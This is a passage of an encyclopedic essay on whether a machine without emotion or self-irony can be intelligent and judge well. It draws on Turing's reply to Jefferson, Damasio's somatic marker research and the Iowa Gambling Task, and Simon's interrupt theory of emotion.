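# Whether a machine without emotions or the ability to laugh at itself can be intelligent and exercise sound judgement

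## What does it mean to ask whether intelligence needs emotion, humour or a body?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things people need their minds for, such as proving theorems, translating letters or diagnosing illness. Since the first electronic computers, philosophers, doctors and engineers have argued over whether such a machine could be intelligent if it had no emotions, body or sense of humour, and in particular could not laugh at itself. Some hold that such a machine could never really think. Others accept that it might be very clever but doubt that anyone should leave a decision to it. These are separate objections, and evidence for one may not support the other.

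### Jefferson's demand and Turing's reply

Geoffrey Jefferson gave the best-known statement of the doubt that a machine without emotions can be intelligent. He was professor of neurosurgery at Manchester University, where engineers had recently built one of the first stored-program computers. In *The mind of mechanical man*, his Lister Oration at the Royal College of Surgeons of England on 9 June 1949, Jefferson (1949) said he would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto because of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by a chance arrangement of symbols, and know that it had written it. He thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, misery over its mistakes, or grief when its valves (the glass tubes that did the switching in early computers) fused. A machine might "artificially signal" such feelings, but he dismissed that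 as "an easy contrivance".

Alan Turing, a mathematician who had become chief programmer on the Manchester computer project in 1948, replied to Jefferson in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He proposed a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jefferson's condition seemed to rule out any such test. Turing argued that, taken strictly, it would mean that nobody could know that a machine thinks without being that machine. By the same standard, people could be sure only of their own minds. Since that view makes conversation awkward, he wrote, people go by "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

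Turing then imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would have done as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine says it doesn't think he is serious, so it can tell when someone is teasing it. Turing thought that if the answers kept up that standard, Jefferson would no longer call them an easy contrivance.

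This is a strong argument about evidence, but it does not answer Jefferson's other question, because a machine could pass the examination and feel nothing. Turing more or less admitted this. He granted that there is a mystery about consciousness and denied only that anyone had to solve it before deciding how well a machine can do in his game.

Turing also listed things that people say no machine will ever do, such as be kind, tell right from wrong, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, have a sense of humour, or be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that people seldom support these claims, and he suspected that they had generalised from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for narrow purposes and short of storage. He compared these people with English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

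Turing answered the objection that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought by pointing out that a machine could help to write its own programs or predict the effect of a change in its own structure. This is useful self-reference, but it falls well short of self-irony, which means seeing one's own beliefs, mistakes or aims from outside and finding them open to doubt or ridicule, without giving up on them altogether. A program can tune itself for years without ever treating its aim as a possible mistake. Turing did not reply separately to the objection about humour, and theories differ on what humour does and therefore on what it would add to a mind. He said that building a machine to enjoy strawberries would be idiotic, but that the inability to enjoy them contributes to other lacks, such as the difficulty of people and machines becoming friends in the way that people do with one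 another. This point concerns how people get on with a machine rather than what the machine can do.

Jefferson was not persuaded, and he and Turing argued again in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. According to the introduction to the published text, Turing and Newman easily turned aside most of Jefferson's objections. In a 1960 postscript, Jefferson described his oration as "a protest against jumping to conclusions". He also recalled Turing telling him that a machine might never write a sonnet Jefferson could understand, but would soon write one that another computer might enjoy. If Turing meant that partly at his own expense, it is a fair example of self-irony, because he made fun of his conviction while still holding it.

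### Felt and functional emotion

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, held that the real question is "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions". He was rejecting the view, shared by Jefferson and Turing, that emotion is something a machine might or might not have on top of its intelligence. His book treats a mind as a crowd of simple agents, none of them intelligent alone, and illustrates emotion with a researcher who is falling asleep over a problem. The agent called Work cannot switch off Sleep directly, but it can call up a fantasy of a rival, Professor Challenger. This rouses Anger, which keeps Sleep away. Minsky considered this as rational as using a stick to reach something beyond one's grasp.

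He argued more generally that any goal, however neutral, will conflict with other goals if it lasts long enough, so a long project needs some defence against competing interests. He thought that clashes between a mind's most insistent goals produce what people call emotional reactions. He also suspected that once engineers give machines the power to alter their own abilities, those machines will need "all sorts of complex checks and balances". The argument makes it plausible that a complicated mind needs ways to protect some goals from others, but it doesn't show that these have to resemble anger or fear.

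Nor does it show that anything has to be felt. Conscious Entities' *What is this thing called love* (2007), a blog post about Minsky, brings this out with the example of anger. A raised pulse and the other bodily changes may well prepare someone to fight. Couldn't the same changes do the same work with no feeling of anger at all? (The post also doubts that rage is much use, since a furious man may argue badly and perhaps fight badly too.)

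A felt emotion is consciously experienced. A functional emotion is an internal state that affects behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not it is felt. A machine would have functional fear if it had a state that made it more cautious after a near miss, shifted its attention towards threats and faded as the danger passed. Jefferson asked for felt emotion, whereas Minsky's argument, if it succeeds, shows only that intelligence needs functional emotion. A machine that prints "I am afraid" and carries on exactly as before has neither kind, and does no more than "artificially signal" fear, in Jefferson's phrase.

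### Capability, judgement and goals

"Intelligence" also covers both capability and judgement. Capability is how well a system solves problems and reaches goals, whatever the goals are. Judgement is deciding well when no rule settles the question, which involves seeing what matters, weighing it, and knowing when one may be wrong.

Turing gives an example of a situation that simple rules don't cover. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping is perhaps safest, though it may cause trouble later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but he denied that this puts machines at a disadvantage in principle. People have no complete rulebook either, and it doesn't follow that they obey no laws of nature. A machine could likewise follow physical laws in all its workings without consulting instructions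 for each occasion. The lack of complete rules is therefore a reason to want judgement, but it doesn't settle who or what can have it.

A system's goals are a third thing, separate from both. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, is the claim that more or less any level of capability could go together with more or less any final goal. A very capable machine might aim to cure malaria, win chess games or cover a country with paper clips. The thesis is about what could exist, and is not a prediction of the goals engineers will build into their machines. Some philosophers reject it because they believe that a mind that understood enough would see what is good and want it.

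If the thesis is right, whether a machine is capable and whether it is safe are separate questions. If a machine without emotions could never be generally capable, its lack of emotion would offer some protection, because it could never do very much. But if such a machine could be generally capable, its skill would give no assurance about what it would use that skill for. Adding emotions wouldn't automatically help, since envy and rage are emotions too.

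Minsky noticed that people use the word "machinelike" in two opposite senses, to mean either having no concern about anything or pursuing a single cause implacably. He thought both were stupid, because too little concern produces aimless wandering and too much commitment produces a creature that does only one thing. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis will agree with him about the first but should hesitate over the second, because a machine could plan, learn and improvise superbly while pursuing a goal as stupid as covering a country with paper clips. This doesn't refute Minsky's view of emotion. If every long project needs a defence against distraction, the paper clip project does too, and a machine could have the functional emotions he described while pursuing an absurd aim.

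### Four claims

With these distinctions in hand, the old doubt breaks up into four claims. Without emotion, self-irony or a body:

1. a machine cannot be generally capable;
2. a machine cannot judge well;
3. people cannot predict what a machine will do;
4. people cannot trust a machine.

A machine could do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a hospital lets a program run the queue in its emergency department. The program reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure, test results and notes, estimates the chance that the patient will die within a day, and sends those at greatest risk to the front. It is so capable at this task that on ordinary nights its estimates are more accurate than those of the most experienced nurses.

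One evening an old woman comes in with a sprained wrist. Her readings are good, so the program puts her near the end of the queue. The nurse at the desk notices that the woman's son answers every question for her and that there are older bruises higher up her arm, and takes her to a private room to talk. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine departs from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which it works as designed but reaches a false result. The program has arguably made neither, since the woman's risk of dying that night really was low. But it still failed in judgement, because that risk was the wrong thing to measure in her case and the program had no way of detecting this.

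The staff could have predicted the ranking perfectly from the numbers, because the program always uses the same ones. A later version, built from thousands of nurses' decisions, might instead make wise choices that nobody on the ward could foresee or explain.

The hospital may have excellent grounds to rely on its program, in the sense of expecting it to perform. On many accounts, trust also involves expecting goodwill or answerability, which a good record doesn't supply. Suppose the program ranks a man low and he dies after waiting four hours. Even if no one could have done better on the evidence, his widow may still want somebody to answer for his death.

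The story doesn't prove that the program needed feelings. A nurse at the end of a double shift might also have missed the bruises. The designers might add a rule to call a human whenever someone else speaks for the patient, but they would then be writing rules for one eventuality after another, a task Turing thought impossible to finish. Whether a system without feelings could manage without such rules is an empirical question.

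### What the doubt looks like now

In his short 2026 book *Die vierte Kränkung* ("the fourth blow", or "offence"), the German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski accepts that machines can do a great deal but still doubts that they equal people. Sigmund Freud had counted three blows that science dealt to human vanity: Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin gave people the same ancestors as apes, and Freud himself found that the ego "is not master in its own house". The fourth is that machines will outdo people at intelligence. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint, Safranski replies that intelligence was never what made humans special. He says they are special because of *Geist*, a German word that lies somewhere between "mind" and "spirit", and he describes people as living spirit and AI as dead spirit.

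In a podcast covered by Krone's *Safranski erklärt, warum KI den Menschen kränkt*, Safranski contrasts AI with living intelligence, which he says sits in a body and is always surrounded by moods and memories, so that no one thinks in a purely rational vacuum. He expects that people will soon have no chance against AI in mathematics and chess, and he is content to leave these to the machines. The reviewer in Watson's *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten* gives a longer list of what he finds missing in AI: feelings, fear, care, empathy, morality, an unconscious, a will, and any relation to itself.

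The list mixes things that behaviour could reveal with things that it could not. By watching a machine closely, people could learn something about whether it keeps track of its own errors, but much less about whether it feels anything. Safranski also reproduces an exchange in which the chatbot ChatGPT remarks that it can't suffer, marvel or die. This is weak evidence for his side, because ChatGPT learned from human writing, where that thought would have appeared many times. The Bloomberg columnist objects that Safranski assumes AI can never become conscious, when science has barely begun to understand consciousness. More importantly for the four claims, even if AI has no *Geist*, someone still has to show that decisions made without it are worse, because *Geist* might be what gives a human life its worth and still have little bearing on who should run the hospital queue.

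Another German philosopher, Markus Gabriel, takes a different view, on which a machine can judge rather well but still should not be given decisions to make. In Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Interview mit Markus Gabriel* he calls AI systems unbeatably efficient at whatever a computer can process digitally, but says that on no account would he let them make political decisions or steer a society. Yet he also thinks that an ordinary AI system makes better moral judgements than many people, who favour their friends and invent excuses for themselves.

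### Any mind, or the human one

The word "needs" is ambiguous in all four claims. Emotion might be necessary for any mind that thinks well, or it might just be how humans happen to do it. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Subhomoy Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, turns this distinction into a formal test. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain, given enough time and information. He accepts a property as a requirement only if a system without it would fail to meet that definition across some substantial class of domains, so it is not enough that humans have the property. He also rejects the search for a single missing ingredient, such as a body, and argues that general intelligence depends on many requirements that do not reduce to one another.

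The test is the right one, but it is hard to apply. As Bakshi acknowledges, human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, and one example cannot show which features are essential. Anyone who generalises from it is like Turing's English child, who has met only one language and takes it for language itself. The neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients made bad decisions after brain damage dulled their emotions, although their measured intelligence held up. These cases can show what emotion does in a human brain, but they cannot by themselves show that a mind built differently would need it too.

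## What happens to human judgement when emotion is impaired?

Damasio's best-known patient is a man he called Elliot, whose story he told in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had a job, a wife and children when he began to have severe headaches and lose his concentration. He had a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes that cover the brain. It had grown to the size of a small orange and was pushing both frontal lobes upwards. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. The damage was greatest in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the frontal lobes and near the midline, and was worse on the right side. The regions that control movement and language were intact.

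After the operation Elliot could talk, remember and calculate as well as before, but he could not keep a job. When he had a client's documents to sort, he might stop at one and read it, carefully and intelligently, for the rest of the day. Or he might spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort by date, size or relevance. His employers dismissed him. He ignored his friends' warnings, went into business with a disreputable partner and lost all his savings. His marriage and a later one both ended.

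Damasio looked for a hidden loss of intelligence and found none. Elliot's IQ was in the superior range. He easily passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the examiner changes the sorting rule partway through and patients with frontal damage tend to keep using the old one. He also made sensible estimates of quantities such as the number of giraffes in New York City. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then tested his social understanding, asking, for example, how someone who has broken a spouse's flowerpot might prevent a quarrel. Elliot did as well as healthy people or better, and he reasoned about moral dilemmas at an advanced level. After one session, in which he had proposed plenty of workable options, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

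Elliot had kept his capability on any problem with clear edges and lost his judgement. (In the end the loss of judgement cost him capability too, since he could no longer reach his own goals.)

Damasio admitted that he had focused so long on Elliot's intelligence that he had overlooked his emotions. Elliot described the ruin of his life like a spectator, and Damasio felt that he suffered more hearing the story than Elliot did telling it. When another colleague, Daniel Tranel, showed Elliot pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that subjects that had once stirred him no longer did. Damasio described this condition as "to know but not to feel". He later studied twelve patients with this type of damage, and all of them made poor decisions and had flat emotions.

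Elliot is only one case, but he kept his sense of humour after he lost strong feeling and good judgement. Damasio found him quietly funny, with a more engaging wit than some people he knew.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

To explain such cases, Damasio imagined a business owner deciding whether to meet a possible client who could bring in a great deal of money but is the arch-enemy of the owner's best friend. Under what Damasio called the "high-reason" view, the owner should work out the consequences of each option, estimate their value and choose the best option. Damasio thought that anyone who relied on this method alone would take far too long or never finish. The owner would have to estimate the value of the future business, the value of the friendship and how quickly the pain of losing a friend fades, then convert these estimates to a common scale, and would forget earlier results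 along the way.

Damasio's alternative starts with learning. When a choice turns out badly, the person's heart, gut, muscles and skin respond in ways that feel unpleasant. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex receives signals about both the situation and the state of the body, and it stores the connection between them. When the person later considers a similar choice, this region can set off the same bodily state again. The owner pictures his friend catching him at lunch with the enemy, and his stomach turns. That gut feeling is a somatic marker, from *soma*, the Greek for body. It draws his attention to the danger and may remove the option before he has calculated anything. Ordinary reasoning then deals with the options that remain. A pleasant marker acts as an incentive, and Damasio thought that this was how people put up with surgery or medical school for the sake of something better later.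 He also suggested that markers help people hold the important options in mind long enough to compare them.

The hypothesis requires less bodily change and less feeling than this example implies. Damasio held that with experience the brain can skip the bodily change, and the regions that map the body behave as if it had happened. He called this an "as if" loop. He also held that a marker can tilt a person towards or away from an option without reaching consciousness. Somatic markers are therefore always functional emotions, but people only sometimes feel them.

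If the hypothesis is right, a patient like Elliot can imagine many futures, but none of them attracts or repels him. Damasio and Tranel looked for a physical sign of this by measuring how well patients' skin conducted electricity, which increases slightly when emotion makes the sweat glands more active. Patients with frontal damage showed this response when a sudden noise startled them or when they took a deep breath, so they were still able to produce it. But when the researchers showed them a long series of slides with occasional disturbing pictures, their skin did not respond at all. They could still describe the pictures afterwards and explain what was horrible about them. The damage had evidently broken a link between understanding a picture and reacting to it, but the experiment could not show whether such reactions help people make decisions.

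### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, who worked in Damasio's laboratory, devised a card game to test how impaired emotion affects judgement. In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave each player $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Players had to turn over one card at a time, from any deck, and make as much profit as they could. Every card paid some money, but some also carried a penalty. Nobody told the players how the decks differed or that the game would stop after a hundred cards.

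| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | loss of $250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | loss of $250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | gain of $250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | gain of $250 |

Players should therefore avoid the generous decks. At these rates a hundred cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the whole loan, while a hundred from C and D would earn $2,500. Players cannot easily work this out as they go, so they have to rely on a rough impression of which decks are risky. Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy people with superior memories to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, but even these people could not give the net figures.

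The 44 healthy players tried all the decks and leaned towards A and B at first, but then moved to C and D, usually within the first thirty cards, according to Damasio. The seven patients kept going back to A and B. They were a man identified as E.V.R., whose test results match Elliot's, and six others with similar damage. Halfway through the game they had typically run out of money and needed another loan. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain played like healthy people, so brain damage in general did not explain the result. Practice did not help E.V.R., who played as badly on three later occasions, the last six months on. Elliot knew by the end of a game which decks were bad, but still did no better when he played again.

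Bechara and colleagues tested whether the patients were just greedy or indifferent to loss by reversing the game, so that the penalties came at once and the rewards later. The patients now seemed to be put off by the immediate penalties and to miss the later rewards, which suggested that they were short-sighted rather than greedy or indifferent to loss. Either they could not hold a future outcome in mind for long enough, or they could, but it did not seem good or bad to them. Only the second explanation fits the somatic marker hypothesis.

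Skin conductance offered a way to choose between them. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) reports measurements from seven patients and twelve healthy people during the game. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, patients with this damage responded to wins and losses after they happened but did not develop the responses that healthy players came to show before choosing from a bad deck. Damasio's hypothesis predicts this pattern.

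Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, recorded players' choices and skin responses and asked them what they understood about the game. They reported that healthy players began to choose well before they could say which strategy was best, as if guided by bodily reactions. They concluded that without such unconscious biases, conscious knowledge may not be enough to produce good choices.

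### What the critics found

The 1997 result depends on how well the questions revealed what the players knew. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions had been too vague. They had one group of healthy people play the game under the original procedure and another answer a much more detailed questionnaire. As *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes it, the second group rated each deck, gave their reasons, and estimated its average wins and losses and how many losses it would bring in ten cards. Players who were choosing well could usually say enough to justify their choices, so they had no obvious need for bodily signals to guide them.

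Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. This reply is fair but limited. The hypothesis allows markers to be conscious, so it is compatible with players knowing what they are doing. It is also still supported by the case of Elliot, who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. But Maia and McClelland did remove the most striking evidence that emotion guides choices before reason does.

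In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered a different account. They argued that the patients' problem was with reversal learning, or giving up a preference after the facts that supported it have changed. The order of the cards makes this plausible. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the original order, in which the first eight cards of deck B bring only wins and the ninth brings a $1,250 penalty, so players learn to like the deck and then have to unlearn it. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people.

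This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the card game measures the use of gut feelings in general, because the patients could evidently learn to avoid a bad deck if they had not started out liking it. Trouble with reversal learning explains Elliot's life less well. Clinging to an old preference might explain why he persisted in a failing business, but hardly why he spent an afternoon choosing a filing system. Reversal learning may also depend on emotion. A person who has loved a deck and then lost $1,250 on it may need to feel dismay before they stop choosing it. Or some process that nobody would call an emotion might lower the deck's value in the brain. The results with the reordered cards are consistent with both possibilities.

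Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence reviewed the hypothesis in 2006 and found it elegant but short of supporting evidence. Later work has not added much. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, gathered twenty studies of skin conductance during the game, with 1,364 healthy participants in total. In the fifteen studies that allowed the comparison, people with stronger responses before choosing played better, but the correlation was only 0.22, which means that about 5 per cent (0.22 squared) of the variation in scores went along with the skin response. Eight studies measured the difference in response between good and bad decks, which was smaller still (r = 0.10). Simonovic and colleagues also suspected that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones. Findings also differ on what the skin responds to. One team found stronger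 responses before the good decks, and another found that the reaction after a card mattered more than the anticipation before it.

Some researchers altogether reject the idea that bodily responses guide decisions. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, calls Damasio's hypothesis a weakened version of the James–Lange theory, a nineteenth-century account on which emotional feelings depend on feedback from the body, and argues that the evidence against an important role for such feedback is overwhelming. Damasio's reasoning also has a gap. The brain must already have evaluated an outcome to trigger the right bodily response, so it is unclear why it should then wait for feedback from the body. His "as if" loop weakens this objection but gives up much of what made the hypothesis distinctive. The remaining claim, that decisions depend on quick,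 learned evaluations of the options, is easier to defend and does not depend on bodily feedback.

### When less emotion helps

Damasio did not claim that somatic markers always improve decisions. A patient with ventromedial damage (not Elliot) once drove to the laboratory over icy roads. The woman in front of him skidded, panicked, braked and went into a ditch. He drove calmly over the same patch, remembering not to brake on ice. The next day, Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. He spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. When the researchers finally told him to come on the later date, he said that was fine. He could drive safely by following a procedure he knew, but he had no procedure for choosing a date. Since hardly anything was at stake, he needed a sense that the choice was not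 worth half an hour.

Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues tested the lesson of the icy road in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005). They gave each participant $20. In each of twenty rounds, the participant could keep a dollar or invest it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50. An invested dollar was therefore worth $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to invest every time. Someone who did so had only about a 13 per cent chance of ending up with less than $20.

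Fifteen patients took part with damage to regions involved in emotion. Eight of them had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial region, and the others to the amygdala or to areas that map the body. These patients invested in 83.7 per cent of rounds, compared with 57.6 per cent for nineteen healthy people and 60.7 per cent for seven patients whose damage lay outside the emotion circuits. The difference was greatest after a losing toss. Healthy people then invested only 40.5 per cent of the time, whereas the patients with damaged emotion circuits invested 85.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as after a win. They finished with $25.70 on average and the healthy group with $22.80. (The earnings are a rougher guide than the investment rates, because the coin had a say in them. The seven comparison patients invested slightly more often than the healthy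 group and still ended with only $20.07.)

All fifteen had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. Indifference to losses, which helps when the bets are good and is ruinous when they are bad, does not quite explain both results, because the patients of 1994 did avoid a deck for a few turns after a heavy loss. Shiv and colleagues also pointed out that their players knew the odds, while players of the card game have to discover them. The researchers did not know whether people use different brain processes in the two cases. Knowing the odds reduces the need for judgement, because players can decide by a rule (invest whenever the average return is above a dollar). The experiment shows that fear can stop people from following a good rule, but it does not show how well the patients would do at finding one.

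In a later study at Oxford, the neurologist Sanjay Manohar and colleagues tested one patient with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain and sixteen others with frontal lesions. They also found that such damage can make decisions more rational in some respects (PsyPost, *Study suggests that prefrontal cortex damage can have a paradoxical effect*, 2021). Outside the laboratory, however, people with damage to the emotional side of the brain typically lose their jobs and their friends, according to Baba Shiv (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

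### Moral dilemmas

Moral questions are a better test of judgement than the card game and the coin game, but because the experimenter doesn't have a known right answer, it is harder to say who has judged well. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compares how people responded to a series of dilemmas. Six had ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain, twelve had brain damage elsewhere, and twelve were healthy (NEJM Clinician). Some of the dilemmas set the welfare of a group against an act that most people find repellent, such as pushing a stranger to his death to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. The six patients with ventromedial damage were unusually willing to approve of such acts, but they answered other kinds of dilemma much like everyone else.

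Koenigs and colleagues called this pattern "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Kahane and Shackel (2008) objected that the dilemmas did not justify the word. They argued that researchers must classify dilemmas by their content to show that people lean towards utilitarianism, whereas Koenigs and colleagues had classified them by how people behave and feel when they face them. A patient who approves of pushing the stranger may have added up the lives, or he may just not feel the horror that makes other people refuse.

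In either case emotion seems to affect the verdict, but whether it improves it depends on ethics rather than neurology. A utilitarian could say that the patients saw clearly and the healthy people were squeamish, while someone who believes people have a right not to be sacrificed to save others would say the healthy people were right. The experiment also makes Saver's results with Elliot less surprising. One of Saver's dilemmas was whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and people can reason about theft without imagining themselves pushing a stranger.

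### From patients to machines

Brain scans can show that a region is active while someone makes a moral decision, but not whether the region produces the decision or merely reacts to it. Lesions are better evidence of causes. If people decide badly after losing one region, and people who lose a different region do not, the first region, or some connection that runs through it, probably contributes to good decisions. The Iowa studies provide good evidence for this limited conclusion.

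It is harder to be sure that the missing contribution is emotion, because a tumour or a stroke does not damage emotion alone. Theories of what the prefrontal cortex does remain nebulous, as Manohar told PsyPost, and range from planning and imagining alternatives to valuing rewards and understanding other people. Damage to any of these abilities might impair a person's decisions, while a related but separate effect of the injury dulled their emotions. The patient groups are also small and are not random samples. Bechara and colleagues chose patients for the 1994 experiment partly because they already had a record of bad decisions. That is a sensible way to study what has gone wrong in such patients, but it cannot show how often the same damage leaves judgement intact.

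There are further difficulties in drawing conclusions about machines from these patients. Elliot had lived for decades with normal emotions before he lost them, and had learned about other people during that time. A machine built without emotions would have no such past. The nearest human comparison is someone who suffers the damage in infancy. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues' *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* describes a man whose surgeons had removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. He reached the normal milestones and had only mild difficulties in his first years at school, but by the age of nine he lacked motivation and had little to do with other people. This suggests that emotion helps children acquire judgement as well as helping adults use it. Even he differed from a machine, however, because he had the rest of a human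 brain, which evolved to work with the part he had lost.

A lorry is very hard to steer when its power steering fails, but that does not mean a bicycle needs power steering. Similarly, a machine might manage without emotional signals, though the evidence from patients does not show that it would. Nor is that evidence a reason to expect an emotionless machine to invest as well as Shiv's patients did, because they still had human reasoning, memories and understanding of money.

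Damasio's general argument may apply to machines better than his cases do. He held that pure calculation fails because people's attention and memory are so limited, and he conceded that a pure reasoner would do better with pencil and paper if there were no hurry. A computer has much more memory, but it can still run out of time, because the possible consequences of a choice may multiply faster than any machine can examine them. It would then need some way to decide which ones to ignore.

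## Why might any thinking system need something that does the work of emotion?

Several psychologists, philosophers and engineers have argued that a thinking machine would need something that functions like emotion, because any machine can run out of time. They base their arguments on the problems a mind has to solve rather than on studies of brain injuries, so the arguments could apply directly to machines.

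### Interrupts

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that human thinking starts out tied to emotion and nearly always serves several motives at once, while computer programs had no emotions and pursued one goal. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, thought this was a fair criticism of the programs of the day. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he tried to answer it by working out what emotion would do in an information-processing system. He wanted to explain people and said he was not writing about what computers can do, but most of his reasoning would apply to both.

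Simon assumed that a mind attends to only a few things at a time. He argued that parts that work in parallel and depend on each other need a coordinator, which has to handle things in sequence. Such a system can still serve many goals. It can put them in a queue, give each one a fixed share of its time, or look for actions that satisfy several conditions together, such as a meal that relieves hunger, is legally obtained and meets the social rules for dinner. It also needs rules for when to stop, which might be when it reaches a goal, when the result is good enough, when its time is up, or when every method has failed. Simon called the last two rules "impatience" and "discouragement", but a system could implement them with a timer and a checklist of methods.

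Simon concluded that a system can have many motives without any special mechanism for emotion. This is a problem for Minsky's later suggestion that clashes between goals produce emotional reactions, because a system can also settle those clashes by putting its goals in a queue.

Dealing with goals one at a time in a queue fails when some of them have deadlines. A rabbit that finishes its meal before responding to a hawk may be killed. Simon therefore held that a mind in a dangerous world must have an interrupt system, in which one process watches for urgent needs more or less continuously and another can set aside the current work when one arises. The trigger might be a loud noise, a worrying memory or a bodily need. In his example, hunger and thirst grow with the hours spent without food or water, faster for whichever the body has less of in reserve, and each interrupts once it passes a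 threshold.

Simon identified this interrupt system with emotion. Sudden, intense events interrupt what people are doing, rouse their bodies and bring on feelings. He thought the interruption came first. He noted that animals still behave emotionally after losing most of the connections between the brain and the nerves that rouse the body. He supposed that feelings came from bodily arousal, and largely left them out of his theory.

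The theory explains why a novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road, and why the interruptions and signs of alarm stop with practice. It also explains why other people stir up so much emotion, since they are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings. According to the theory, emotion does harm when the interruptions come so often that they disrupt the response they prompted.

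Simon makes a strong case for interrupts, but they are very easy to build. A laptop interrupts what it is doing when someone presses a key, and nobody would call that an emotion. Functional fear would have to do more, such as making the machine more cautious after a near miss and then fading. Simon went some way towards this by letting his system learn which events should interrupt it. He also admitted that "emotion" covers varied phenomena, and that his theory probably didn't explain why people are moved by music.

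A machine might escape some of the pressure by running several copies of itself, one for each job, which a person can't do. But the copies would still compete for anything that only one of them could use at a time, such as a robot's arm or the money in an account.

### An extra part or a by-product?

Simon described emotion as a mechanism that designers could add to a system that already thinks. The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his colleague Monica Croucher thought it would arise without being added. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) traces emotions to interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. Satisfying or violating one motive, or merely imagining that this has happened, can disturb the processes that other motives have started. On this view, understanding emotion requires studying the architecture of the whole mind. When someone suggested in a 1990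 online discussion that emotions might emerge from the behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world, Sloman (1990) replied that he and Croucher had argued to that effect.

The title of their paper is therefore a prediction rather than advice to engineers. If they were right, a company could build a robot with many motives and limited time, never mention emotion in the design, and still find that one concern kept interrupting the others. The company could not prove that the robot lacked functional emotions by pointing out that nobody had programmed any. But the argument also makes emotion look less like a tool, because some of these interruptions may be useful and others may just result from a system having more concerns than it can handle.

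In *Do Intelligent Robots Need Emotion?* (2017), the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa went further than Simon. He argued that the significance of what a robot perceives and plans should enter into all its computations, and that designers should not add emotion to a finished robot to express its internal states or create urgency. He conjectured that nobody could build a sophisticated AI out of separate cognitive and emotional modules. The conjecture is plausible, but it relies heavily on how brains mix cognition and emotion. Brains are the only example, and evolution may have mixed the two because it had to adapt what was already there.

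### The frame problem

An interrupt can make a system stop what it is doing, but the system still has to decide what to think about next, which is a version of the frame problem.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original problem in 1969, when they were trying to represent the effects of actions in formal logic. When a robot moves a cup, the cup's position changes, but the colour of the walls and the price of bread stay the same. If the programmers list only what changes, the robot cannot deduce that everything else has stayed the same, but adding everything that doesn't change makes the list unmanageably long. Logicians now have several good ways round this.

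Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of how a mind finds the relevant part of what it knows without searching through all of it. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that sits beside a ticking bomb and uses up its time considering everything it knows. A rule to ignore irrelevant facts would not help if the robot had to examine each fact to see whether the rule applied. As Ronald de Sousa asked in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), "how do we know it is irrelevant unless we have already retrieved it?"

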